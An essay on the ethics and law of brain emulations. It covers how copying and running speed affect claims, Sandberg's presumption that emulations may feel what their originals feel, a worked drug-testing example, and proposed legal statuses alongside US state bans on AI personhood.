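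A waiting period would defeat this plan, unless the mind paid for a million computers until the wait ended. Splitting a single benefit among the copies would also defeat it, but an emulation that gets 1/21 of the electricity it needs may have to stop running, a risk that splitting a vote does not carry. A government could not fairly refuse support to copies that stay separate and need it, so a bond from their creator makes more sense for benefits than for votes.

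Even honest claims could exhaust public funds. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. As the digital population grew, the equal share would fall below what a human needs to survive, though a digital mind might still live on it. Paying according to benefit would not help humans either, because the same money might buy a human one day of life and a digital mind a year. They also suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. Belrose quotes this passage as an example of where belief in conscious AI leads.

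Shulman and Bostrom call a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency a *super-beneficiary*, and one with a higher moral status than humans a *super-patient*. The super-beneficiary comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from every sacrifice that a utilitarian should apparently give it everything. Some of the ways they describe of becoming a super-beneficiary, such as having pleasures beyond the human range, would require redesigning a mind, so they are not open to a faithful emulation. But an unaltered emulation could copy itself, live on few resources and run fast, so it could have very large claims without any special moral status.

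One could avoid those claims by not making such beings. On *person-affecting* views, people have reasons to benefit those who exist but no duty to create happy people. Copying blurs the distinction between benefiting and creating people, because a copy might be a new person or additional life for an existing one. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases like Parfit's to argue that these views either face versions of their rivals' problems or are not so person-affecting after all. The views also give little help once the copies exist.

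Shulman and Bostrom recommend compromise. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a utilitarian who cared only about total welfare would have almost everything she wanted. Humans might also be nearly as well off as if they had kept everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. Without that wealth, nearly all humans would die, since 0.01% of today's resources could not sustain them. Even in a rich future, humans would need some assurance that a vast digital majority would keep the agreement.

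### Time for a fast emulation

Speed can increase an emulation's claims as much as copying can. At a thousand times human speed, one second of outside time lasts about 17 minutes for the emulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation that watches a coffee mug fall while it finishes the morning paper and sends a few emails. In a calendar year, it would experience a thousand years, the same total as a thousand copies running at human speed. If only the amount of experience matters, the two cases are equal, but under one person, one vote, the copies have a thousand votes and the fast emulation has one.

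A waiting period for new copies would also have to specify whether time is measured by the copy's clock or an outside one. A copy at this speed could complete a five-year wait on its own clock in less than two days of outside time.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, though they don't argue for it. Where the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." Suppose a human and an emulation running about 1,000 times faster are in equally severe pain. The emulation experiences about 17 more minutes of pain for each second of delay, so the principle favours helping it first. A simpler solution might be for the operator to pause the emulation until help arrives.

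Suppose the emulation commits fraud and a judge sentences it to four years in prison. The emulation would experience four calendar years as 4,000 years, which is grossly excessive for fraud, but four years of its own time would be over in about 35 hours for its victims.

The right measure of time depends on the purpose of the sentence. If the judge wants to punish the emulation or give it time to reform, the time it experiences matters, but if the purpose is to keep it away from the public, calendar time matters. The prison could satisfy both by running the emulation at human speed, so that it experiences four years in four calendar years. The prisoner would still lose more than a human would, because any friends who kept running at full speed would live 4,000 years before its release. To protect the public with as little suffering as possible, the prison could instead run the emulation a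 thousand times slower than a human, so that it experiences the four years as a day and a half. Either way, the judge would have to set the speed as well as the length, because otherwise whoever controlled the computer could make the emulation experience a four-year sentence as 4,000 years.

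## How to treat emulations whose status is unknown

A laboratory has to decide what it may do to an emulation as soon as the emulation is running, probably long before anyone knows whether emulations can feel. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 report on brain emulation that left ethics aside, proposes a rule in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He thinks it best to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it correspondingly, as quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*

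Sandberg bases his rule on the consequences of two possible mistakes, not on a claim that an emulated mouse feels pain. If the emulation feels nothing, a laboratory that treats it gently wastes some time and money. If it does feel pain and the laboratory treats it as a file, an animal suffers. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, describes this approach as being safe rather than sorry.

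The presumption is therefore a rule for conduct, not a criterion of personhood. A hunter who sees something move behind a bush should hold his fire in case it is a person, but holding fire doesn't make it one. Sparing an emulation pain usually takes little from other people, whereas giving it a vote or an inheritance takes voting power or money from someone else, so caution doesn't clearly favour granting or refusing these. The presumption also doesn't help to decide who owns the house in Case 1, because that depends on who is the same individual as the original, which is not a mental property.

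Because the standard is based on how the original is treated, it has the same faults as that treatment. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. A laboratory that followed only that Act would therefore have no obligations to an emulated mouse.

The same weakness affects a proposal to start with insects. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) recommends using insect emulations to develop ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human, because people could too easily dismiss a human emulation as non-human and run painful experiments on it. But hardly anyone protects real flies, so a laboratory could treat its virtual flies the same way and learn very little about how to treat a person.

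### A mouse run 10,000 times

Suppose a drug company has a working emulation of a mouse and wants to test a painkiller on it. Each run starts from the same saved file. A simulated clamp pinches the mouse's tail for ten minutes while the software records the brain's response to one dose. The company plans 10,000 runs, which would add up to about 69 days of pain if the emulation can feel any.

The 10,000 runs would replace an experiment on 100 live mice in which each mouse would be in pain for ten minutes. Let *p* be the probability that the emulation feels pain as a mouse does. The expected number of painful sessions is 10,000*p* for the software and about 100 for the animals. These are equal when *p* is 1%. For someone who puts *p* at 10%, the software experiment is ten times as bad.

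A value of *p* below 1% would be hard to defend. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median estimate was a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. This suggests that few of the experts would dismiss the question. It isn't an estimate of *p*, though, because an expert could accept the possibility and still doubt that this program on this machine feels anything.

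The expected number also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Because all the runs use the same software, a *p* of 1% means a 99% chance that the experiment is harmless and a 1% chance that the company has caused 10,000 painful sessions, not that one run in a hundred hurts. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters has a reason to be stricter than the expected number implies.

The company would gain very little by replying that repeats of one mouse don't count separately. Kent takes seriously the view that identical lives add no value, and someone might extend it to pain. But identical runs of a deterministic program produce identical data, so a laboratory has almost no reason to make them. Useful runs differ in something, such as the dose, so the experiences would differ too.

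Under the presumption, the company should ask what an ethics committee would allow with live animals. A committee would not normally approve 10,000 mice if the experiment needed only 100. Some ways of reducing pain are also easier in software. If ten seconds of pinching were enough to measure the response, stopping each run then would cut the total from 69 days to about 28 hours. Gizmodo's report of a talk by Sandberg mentions virtual painkillers, which would be no use in this experiment but could remove the pain from many others. Afterwards the company could delete the mouse, since laboratories routinely kill mice at the end of a study.

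If the two kinds of mouse were treated exactly alike, a company that could learn the same thing from 100 live mice or 100 runs would have no reason to prefer the runs. It should choose the runs, because a live mouse almost certainly feels the clamp, while the emulation only may. The presumption therefore makes more sense as a limit on what anyone may do to an emulation than as a claim that both experiments are equally bad. Emulations would not spare animals at first, because researchers need live animals to build an accurate one.

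### Flawed emulations, pauses and deletions

Applying the presumption to human emulations requires many more resources, since the early ones may be damaged. Sandberg reasons that if doctors may not withdraw life support from a human in the same condition, nobody may shut down the emulation. In a passage MercatorNet quotes, he admits that this could leave a large number of "emulation 'patients'" who need significant resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

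An operator could pause an emulation until it can be repaired. A paused emulation presumably feels nothing, and keeping it costs only storage. But a pause that never ends is hard to distinguish from death. According to MacSurfer, Sandberg counts perpetual hibernation among the ethical problems of emulation, along with a "blindingly monotonous environment". MercatorNet asks whether emulations could demand to be run from time to time, and Gizmodo asks whether they would have a right to run at human speed so that they could take part in society. A reasonable rule might allow a pause while somebody is working on a repair, and require the operator to justify it again at fixed intervals.

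Deletion is harder to judge by analogy. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and it irreversibly ends experience and identity. These harms are usually connected, but with software one can occur without the others. Someone restored from a backup, as Shriya was, has undergone only what Sandberg calls a partial death. The rule of treating an emulation like its original doesn't help here, because mice and humans can't be restored from backups.

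Consent has a similar problem. A volunteer may accept risks to herself, but in Case 2 she goes home after the scan and the emulation lives with the consequences. In Case 1 she has consented on her own behalf only if she survives as the emulation. Even then, people in medical research can normally change their minds, so the emulation would need a way to ask the operator to stop, and a badly damaged one might be unable to ask. Researchers could have volunteers record in advance what should happen if the emulation goes wrong, as some patients do with a living will. The emulation would start with the volunteer's values, so her instructions would be good evidence of what it would want, but they shouldn't override a clear objection from the emulation.

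### Should anyone make them?

Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest considering an Excluded Middle Policy, under which people would create only artificial minds whose moral status is clear one way or the other. The policy is meant to avoid cases like one they imagine, in which an artificial mind says "ow!" when somebody hits its toe and professes love for its friends, but the best-informed experts disagree about whether it feels anything. If society wrongly decides that it doesn't, people may commit slavery and murder without realising it, and if society wrongly decides that it does, they may sacrifice real human interests for machines that have no interests.

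Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy is about whether to create an emulation, while Sandberg's presumption is about how to treat one after it is created. Schwitzgebel and Garza also take the mistake of treating a program that has no experiences as a person more seriously than Sandberg does, because it can hurt people.

For human emulations, the policy would amount to a ban until most experts accept a theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Garza call developing a good theory a moral imperative if work on more sophisticated AI continues. A ban would stop researchers from learning by building emulations, but it might not delay that theory much, since a faithful emulation would report experiences whether or not it had any. The policy is least attractive in Case 6, where a man needs artificial neurons to replace diseased ones. It would be cruel to stop his treatment halfway to keep his moral status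 clear, because he already exists and his surgeons are trying to keep him alive rather than create somebody.

Bradley and Saad (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company that builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, like the mind in Case 5. At first she is barely coherent. After the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she needs about another million to think consistently.

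The company then tries to align her goals with human values. It tricks her into believing that she has escaped, erases her memory whenever she makes an undesirable choice, and alters her until she stops making such choices. It also finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state.

Bradley and Saad argue that doing such things to a human would be grossly wrong. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that people should hold off until the ethical problems are resolved. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, or that most emulations would go through everything Emma does. Still, rules about pain would not be enough to protect her, because the company could block every painful signal and still deceive her daily. The early stages may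 be worse, because nobody could explain to her what was happening or ask whether she wanted it to continue.

### Vulnerability and institutions

An emulation could be in danger even if everyone agreed that it was a person, because anyone with access to its computer might erase, edit or secretly copy it. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. Someone is vulnerable to another person if she needs something to flourish but lacks it, can get it only from that person, and that person is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so she is less vulnerable if more people can supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if the supplier is less free to refuse. An emulation with an adult's mind could remain as dependent on others as a small child for its whole existence.

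Adults often choose to depend on others, as when they board a plane, but nobody can ask an emulation for its consent before it exists. To test whether imposing such dependence is acceptable, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that can kill the child or change its personality, and only a man named Balthasar will control the device.

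Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. Real people are mostly self-interested, so the answer depends on whether institutions give Balthasar reasons to behave well. Chomanski concludes that the same is true of creating emulations, and that their vulnerability is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics.

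Chomanski is pessimistic about licensing and monitoring the makers of emulations and about punishing abuse. Interest groups might capture the licensing body, as critics of licences for parents have predicted would happen under that scheme. Several studies found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. Sandberg suggests giving emulations legal protection or ownership of their hardware, perhaps with encryption, but Chomanski replies that the people enforcing those rights would be no more trustworthy than the makers. Voters might not hold the enforcers to account, because most know little about policy and might not care enough about emulations to learn.

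Chomanski prefers to protect emulations through competition. Emulations that earned money could pay a protection agency and switch to another if it served them badly, or choose their citizenship and pay taxes to whichever government treated them best. Emulated animals couldn't sign contracts, so other people could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That would give plaintiffs a financial interest in finding abused animals but also, Chomanski admits, in animals being abused.

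This proposal compares existing institutions, whose failures researchers have measured, with a market that nobody has tried. It also depends on emulations being able to leave. An operator who controls the computer can stop an emulation from contacting an agency. Even if the emulation moves to another company's server, the old operator may keep a copy and continue to control it. Damaged emulations would be worst off, because they probably couldn't earn enough to buy protection. Some public authority would have to inspect computers and guarantee the right to leave, so the market would need the kind of institution that Chomanski distrusts.

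### Objections to the presumption

Sandberg's presumption seems unlikely to halt useful research on animal emulations, because experiments on live animals continue under ethical rules, and emulations would allow researchers to stop sooner and block more pain. It is more likely to halt research on human emulations. If every failed version becomes a patient, a team that expects to need thousands of attempts might have to stop after the first hundred. Defenders of the presumption should probably accept this. Medical researchers also give up knowledge that they could gain only by mistreating people, and the presumption would at least push researchers to fix their methods on animals first.

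Others will object that concern for software takes attention from beings that certainly suffer. Schwitzgebel and Garza give an extreme example, in which a cute robot and a human stranger fall overboard and a passenger saves the robot because it cries for help so convincingly. The presumption doesn't require that choice. When a rescuer can help only one of two victims, it is reasonable to favour the one who almost certainly feels pain. The costs of caution can also fall mostly on those who choose to make emulations, if they have to set money aside for the emulations' care. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because charities and regulators still have limited time.

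Michael Cook, MercatorNet's editor, uses the presumption to question its premises. He argues that if the capacity to suffer earns protection, we end up giving software enforceable rights, and that this absurd result should make us question whether we have understood animal rights. But the result is absurd only if software can't suffer, which is the point in dispute. If an emulated dog did feel pain, protecting it would be no stranger than protecting a biological dog.

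The presumption that copies should be treated like their original helps least when the copies have conflicting interests. Suppose a laboratory has twenty copies of a woman and can afford to run only ten. Each copy has the same claim, so the presumption doesn't determine which ten to run. Humans with equal claims sometimes draw lots or take turns, and the laboratory could use either method, since copies can be paused while others run.

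A conflict over deletion is harder to resolve. One copy may want to end her life and have every backup destroyed, while another wants to keep the shared file in case of an accident. Destroying the file would remove the second copy's chance of being restored, whereas a human who refuses treatment doesn't remove anyone else's chance of survival. Sandberg told Live Science that the ability to copy, stop and restore emulations "confuses many ethical systems", and his rule needs an addition to handle this conflict.

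### What the public thinks

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave of the Sentience Institute's survey of American adults, conducted in late 2021 with 1,232 respondents. Of those with an opinion, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, the set of beings that count morally.

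The survey also measured how much moral concern people felt for particular kinds of AI. People felt more concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for some other kinds, and they tended to feel more concern for an AI the more closely they thought it was connected to humans. But the differences were modest, and the kind of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

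Later results show both sympathy for sentient AI and opposition to it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) combines the 2021 and 2023 surveys, which had 3,500 responses in total. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning it. The Sentience Institute reports a smaller majority for a ban on developing artificial sentience, 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023.

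These figures are weak evidence of support for the presumption itself, because most of the moral questions stipulate that the AI is sentient. Someone who would respect a sentient emulation may doubt that any emulation is sentient, and so may see no need for caution. But the answers are relevant to the worry about diverted concern. In the 2021 survey, people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to AIs, and vegans gave AIs more than non-vegans did. That doesn't prove that concern for one group causes concern for another, or that people would also give money and time, but it is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of sympathy to divide.

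Approving of a technology is also different from granting status to what it produces. Someone might look forward to uploading themselves and still expect to own any extra copies and put them to work. Someone else might want to ban emulation but insist on treating any emulation made anyway as a person. Pauketat and colleagues found some evidence that the two attitudes are separate. In their data, support for caution about developing sentient AI did not correlate with how much moral consideration people gave such AI.

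## Legal rules written before any emulation exists

Sandberg's presumption is only advice, so a company that finds it expensive can ignore it. A statute would be harder to ignore, and some lawyers have long wanted one. In *Forms of Transhuman Persons and the Importance of Prior Resolution of Relevant Law* (2006), Martine Rothblatt urged scientists and lawyers to discuss together the law on transhumans (people radically altered by technology), as was done for outer space at the first colloquium on space law in 1958. Osborne argues that the law should have a test for synthetic persons before it needs one. Schemes for recognising emulations remain proposals, but several American states have already passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

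### If nobody legislates

Without any new rule, an emulation would probably be property. In *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (JURIST, 2021), João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use the comedy series *Upload* to explore what that could mean. In the series, a company called Horizen copies dying people's minds into a virtual world and charges a monthly fee to keep them there.

In the series *Upload*, uploaded people write prose and invent pranks, and the company Horizen owns the results. Marinotti and Lubin see early signs of this in current law. The U.S. Copyright Office registers only works created by humans. In 2020, a Shenzhen court decided that stories by a program called Dreamwriter were original enough for copyright, but gave the rights to Tencent, which had made the program. If an emulation wrote a novel, the rights could likewise go to the company that made the emulation.

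Nathan, the main character, accepts Horizen's terms of service while he is dying on a hospital trolley. By accepting, he gives up legal personhood, so he can no longer own property, make contracts or sue. As Marinotti and Lubin describe California law, pressure on the person signing isn't enough to defeat a standard-form contract. The terms must also be overly harsh or one-sided, but the courts in the series don't recognize anyone on the server whom the terms could harm.

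A real court might reason differently, because Nathan was still a legal person when he signed and the terms were harsh on *him*. But he died soon afterwards, so somebody else would have to sue. His girlfriend pays for his upload and controls what he buys, wears and eats. If the customer stops paying, the company can delete the upload. Human rights activists in the series want everyone to have access to uploading, but they give little attention to what happens to people once they are uploaded.

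### Muzyka's three statuses

Kamil Muzyka's essay *The Right to be Uploaded* (2013) describes three legal statuses an emulation could have. It could be property, as in *Upload*. It could have some rights without being a person, roughly as livestock does. Its owner then could not harm it by altering it, and could dispose of it only in ways the law allowed. Or it could be a human person. A related paper, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, appeared in 2014.

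Muzyka considers the middle status quite plausible, because lawyers tend to expect a person to have a body and human parents. Muzyka also mentions treating emulations like human remains, which the law protects from desecration. A family might then keep a dead relative in something like an urn and switch him on for birthdays, which Muzyka thinks could drive anyone insane.

The argument for full personhood relies on an analogy with artificial limbs. An artificial arm that the brain controls counts as part of the body, so an artificial brain should count as still containing the human being. The analogy fits the man in Case 6 well, since his new parts took over from old ones, but it fits Case 2 poorly because the woman who walks home still has her own brain and the emulation hasn't replaced anything.

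Under Muzyka's scheme, the legislature would decide the personhood of all emulations at once, based on evidence that they came from human brains, without testing each one's abilities. Muzyka expects that if the law were unclear, anyone rich enough to be uploaded could also pay lawyers to prove that "this here talking box contains a human being".

If the original is dead and the law regards the emulation as the same person, it keeps her rights, fortune and debts, and nobody inherits anything. For an original who is still alive, Muzyka describes three arrangements:

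- The operator keeps the emulation paused until the original dies.
- The emulation spends three to five years as a legal adolescent, and the original must approve most of what it does. It then becomes a separate adult.
- The emulation is an adult from the start, with its own first name and the original's surname. The law treats it as the original's fully grown descendant, and it has no share in her copyrights or seats on company boards.

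The second arrangement makes the original the guardian of someone who may be her rival. In Case 2, both women remember buying the same house, but the emulation would need the original's signature to rent a flat. Another fault, which Muzyka points out, is that the emulation of a five-year-old would become an adult when the child was ten. Muzyka also warns against keeping the emulation subordinate until the original dies and then giving it everything, because the emulation would have a motive to murder the original.

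Treating the emulation as a descendant is the most workable of the three, at least when there is only one emulation. It makes the emulation responsible for its own conduct and doesn't interfere with the original's life. But being someone's child has legal consequences that Muzyka doesn't discuss. In Germany, for example, parents can rarely cut a child out of their estate completely. If the woman in Case 3 had a thousand legal descendants besides her son, his guaranteed share would almost disappear. A legislature could treat the copies as descendants for some purposes but not for inheritance, but it would then have to decide separately whether each right of a child applies to them.

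### Four psychologists and a mock court

Rothblatt (2008), the founder of Terasem, a movement that hopes to preserve minds in digital form, proposed examining each case individually. Two separate teams of two psychologists would judge whether a conscious being in software had the same consciousness as a person who once lived in a body. If they agreed with a probability of 0.8, the being would count as that person's continuation. The precedent was a medical protocol that required patients to spend twenty-five hours in counselling over a year and see two psychologists before sex reassignment surgery.

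It isn't clear what the 0.8 measures. If it is the share of the four psychologists who say yes, the panel has to be unanimous, because three out of four is only 0.75. If each psychologist, judging independently, would recognise a faithful emulation 90% of the time, all four would do so only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so requiring unanimity would exclude about a third of faithful emulations.

Requiring all four psychologists to agree gives less protection against impostors than it would if their chances of being fooled were independent. If those chances were independent and each were one in five, an impostor would get past all four only once in 625 attempts. But a program that has learned someone's stories, jokes and opinions well enough to fool one psychologist will probably fool the others for the same reasons, so their agreement shows that the test is consistent without showing that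 it is correct.

The danger is greater because Rothblatt envisioned software that would regenerate a person from stored material. Sandberg and Bostrom would require a match with the workings of the brain, which an interview can't check. The panel would also have to decide together whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person. Psychologists are well qualified to judge whether someone's manner and memories have stayed the same, but they are no better placed than anyone else to tell whether an emulation feels anything.

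Rothblatt also published two mock trials, in 2003 and 2006. According to *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard 2011), both involved a computer that claimed a right to personhood, with its behaviour as the evidence. In one, the question was whether to stop a company from unplugging the computer. Such a case would be hard to bring in a real court, because normally only a legal person can sue, so a computer would need personhood in order to ask for it. A human would have to sue on its behalf. A stored scan could not ask anyone to do so, and neither could a running emulation whose operator had cut off its messages.

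### Hubbard's capacity test

Hubbard, a law professor, begins with a university computer system that announces one morning that it is a person. It offers to go on giving the university 70% of its capacity in return for power and upkeep. Hubbard argues that such a machine should own itself if its behaviour shows three capacities:

1. It can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication.
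2. It has a sense of being a self and cares about carrying out a plan for its life.
3. It can live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest.

The second condition requires only a little emotion. The machine must care about its own survival and feel that its life has some purpose beyond that. Hubbard borrows an example from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a man whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass. A machine with a similar pleasure would qualify. The third condition requires the machine to understand what humans want from an arrangement and to do its part. It doesn't have to be fond of them. Hubbard doesn't require a sense of justice either, partly because people might refuse to believe that any machine had one, however strong the evidence was.

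Any successful emulation of an ordinary adult would meet all three conditions. It would also have its original's plans, which is a problem in Case 2, where two women would have the same plan for one career and one marriage. Under Hubbard's test, both are persons, but the test doesn't determine how to divide the life between them.

Hubbard designed the test to avoid the question of consciousness. Critics say that a machine might only simulate a mind, and Hubbard replies that people don't apply this doubt to one another. A psychopath may lack ordinary feelings, yet the law imprisons or treats him rather than destroying him as it would a dangerous animal. It also doesn't matter that a machine can be switched off or rewired, since drugs and injuries can switch off human capacities too. Hubbard concludes that reprogramming a self-conscious machine against its will would be like brainwashing or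 lobotomizing it. An operator who edited an emulation to make it more obedient would be reprogramming it in this way.

Hubbard leaves open who would run the test. Passing it gives only a provisional right to self-ownership, which a "very good independent reason" could defeat, and granting the right remains "a matter of law and politics". Hubbard notes that many cultures still deny women full personhood, though women plainly have all the relevant capacities. The most serious reason Hubbard considers for denying the right to a machine that passes is that such machines might replace humans as the dominant species. A thousand copies that each passed might strengthen that reason, even if none of them had done anything wrong.

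Hubbard mostly asks questions about digital copies of humans. Could a copy demand financial support from its original, as a child can from a parent? What rights would several virtual persons on one machine have against each other? How should people treat a self-conscious copy that a fault has left with a mental age of ten?

The three proposals give these results for the six cases, assuming that each emulation works.

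| Case | Muzyka's full personhood | Rothblatt's panel | Hubbard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emulation, original dead | Keeps the woman's rights and debts, if it counts as her | Passes as her continuation | Passes |
| 2. Emulation, original alive | Paused, under guardianship, or an adult descendant | Passes, although she is at home | Passes |
| 3. A thousand copies | Up to a thousand adult descendants | All pass as the same woman | Each passes |
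| 4. Stored scan | Waits to be started | The panel cannot interview it | No behaviour to judge |
| 5. Blended mind | Unclear, with several originals | No single person to compare it with | Passes |
| 6. Brain replaced part by part | Still the same human person | Passes | Passes |

Only Hubbard's test clearly covers the blended mind, because it doesn't refer to an original. For the same reason, it can't settle who gets the house in Case 1.

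### Laws that exclude

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Rost counted at least nine states that had introduced or passed these measures. Tennessee's was still pending when he wrote but has since become law.

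AI was not the main concern in several of these states. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later a state representative introduced a bill against granting such rights, which covered AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the same list of eleven categories from Utah.

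*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) describes an Idaho law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The law exempts cities, companies and any other legal entity that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. Emulations did not exist on that date, so the exemption does not cover them.

Utah's HB 249 bars courts and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence (AGORA, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, 2024). Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies from the "thick" personhood of human citizens. Thin personhood allows its holder to own property, make contracts and go to court, and thick personhood adds political rights such as the vote. Utah's ban covers both, because the law defines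 legal personhood to include the rights of individuals and of other persons.

The Utah law doesn't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an upload could argue that her client's intelligence isn't artificial, since it developed in a human brain and nobody designed or trained it. The state could answer that an emulation is a computer program that thinks, which is what most people mean by AI. If the lawyer won that point, the state could argue instead that the emulation is "an inanimate object", though that term fits the server better than the emulation.

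The last item on Utah's list is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups in the biological classification of living things. An emulation either belongs to none of them or, on a generous view of descent, belongs to *Homo sapiens*, in which case it would meet the law's definition of "human being". The drafters seem to have assumed that everything is either an organism or a thing. There is a fair argument that an upload is neither, but a court would probably be reluctant to find a gap in a law so clearly meant to be exhaustive.

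### Ohio's bill and an uploaded wife

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has the widest definition of AI. It covers any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its outputs by algorithms, rules "or other computational methods". The legislature's page for the bill, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, showed it still in a House committee in late November 2026. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends.

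An emulation is software that computes, learns and solves problems, so the only doubtful word in the bill's definition of AI is "simulating". Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, an emulation does at least as much as a simulation. An upload's lawyer might reply that her client actually thinks rather than simulating thought, but to accept this, a judge would have to find that software has a mind. The bill is meant to prevent that finding. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", and nobody could legally consider them conscious or self-aware.

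Suppose the bill passes and the woman in Case 1 dies on a scanning table in Columbus. Her husband inherits the computer on which her emulation runs. The bill counts as an owner anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, so he becomes the owner of the emulation, possibly alongside the scanning company. He can't be married to it, because AI systems can't be spouses. If it goes back to its old job as a company director, the appointment is void. If it earns money anyway, the money belongs to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and the bill sets no order of priority among them.

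This is close to Horizen's arrangement with its uploads, except that here a statute would take away the upload's rights without requiring her signature.

If the emulation commits fraud, it can't be liable. Responsibility falls on the owner or user who "directed or employed the AI", or on the developer if a design defect caused the harm. That rule suits a company that deploys a chatbot to deal with customers, but it suits the husband much less well, because he neither designed his late wife's character nor told her to cheat anyone. He could also be negligent for failing to supervise her.

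Cases 2 to 5 raise similar problems, but Case 6 is stranger. The man still goes to work, but devices in his head now compute what his neurons used to compute. Read literally, the bill could classify him as a system that simulates human thought by computational methods, and its definition of "person" does not include an AI system. His marriage and his bank account would then be in doubt. A court would almost certainly say that the devices are AI and the man is a natural person who has them. But if a judge can distinguish the person from the devices in Case 6, an upload's lawyer will ask why the judge can't do the same in Case 1. The best answer is that the man still has a living body, though the bill doesn't mention living bodies.

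Ohio's bill would also make it harder to protect emulations than Utah's law does. A legislature can protect something without making it a legal person. Dogs are not legal persons, but cruelty to a dog is a crime. Utah could give emulations the same sort of protection, which would be Muzyka's middle status. In Ohio, a law against causing pain to an emulation would contradict the bill's declaration that AI systems feel nothing for any legal purpose. The legislature would have to amend the declaration or write an exception to it before it could protect a virtual mouse.

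### The legislators' reasons

The main practical reason for these laws is to keep humans accountable. Rost reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Kalantry also worries that if an AI were a legal person, somebody it injured might have to sue it rather than its developers, and it would probably have no money. Companies also limit their owners' liability, but they usually hold some assets. The law could require an AI to carry insurance, but nobody yet knows how much harm an AI could do, or therefore how much insurance would be enough.

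The argument is sound for a product that a company sells, but weaker for an emulation of an adult, who could earn wages, buy insurance and understand a court order. A worker's personhood also does not always protect the employer. If a delivery driver runs someone over at work, the victim can usually sue the company. Lawmakers could make companies that run emulations liable in the same way. California has dealt with the narrower problem of defendants blaming their AI by forbidding them to argue in civil cases that it acted autonomously, a rule that keeps humans responsible whether or not AI is ever a person.

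Other reasons concern what humans are. Tammy Nichols, a former Idaho House member who is now a state senator, told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms". When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered with the phrase *imago dei*, meaning that humans bear God's image. Someone who believes this still has to decide whether an upload bears that image, and the doctrine alone doesn't settle whether the woman in Case 1 survives as the emulation. If she does, it would be odd for scanning to take God's image from her. If she doesn't, the emulation is only a likeness of someone who had it.

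Utah's sponsor, Representative Brooks, relied on definitions. He told the legislature that "a person is a person, and a tree is not." He expects that AI may come to have humanlike features but says that basic principles suggest it isn't a person. A brain emulation would be harder to classify than a tree because it could have a person's memories.

### Embryos and genes

Kalantry noticed that Idaho and Utah, the states with the first and third of these laws, also have laws that treat embryos as people. Idaho's definition of murder covers killing an embryo, and its abortion law defines an unborn child as an individual organism of the species *Homo sapiens* from fertilisation onwards. Kalantry concludes from the legislative record and conversations with sponsors that legislators in both states base legal personhood on genetics. When Kalantry asked Brooks about embryos, he said that "pre-birth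 entities are persons."

Kalantry calls this incoherent, because both states also recognise companies, which have no genes. The objection only partly succeeds, because legislators could answer that all natural persons are genetic humans and companies are legal devices that serve them. That position is consistent, though it is not what Brooks's remark about trees suggests.

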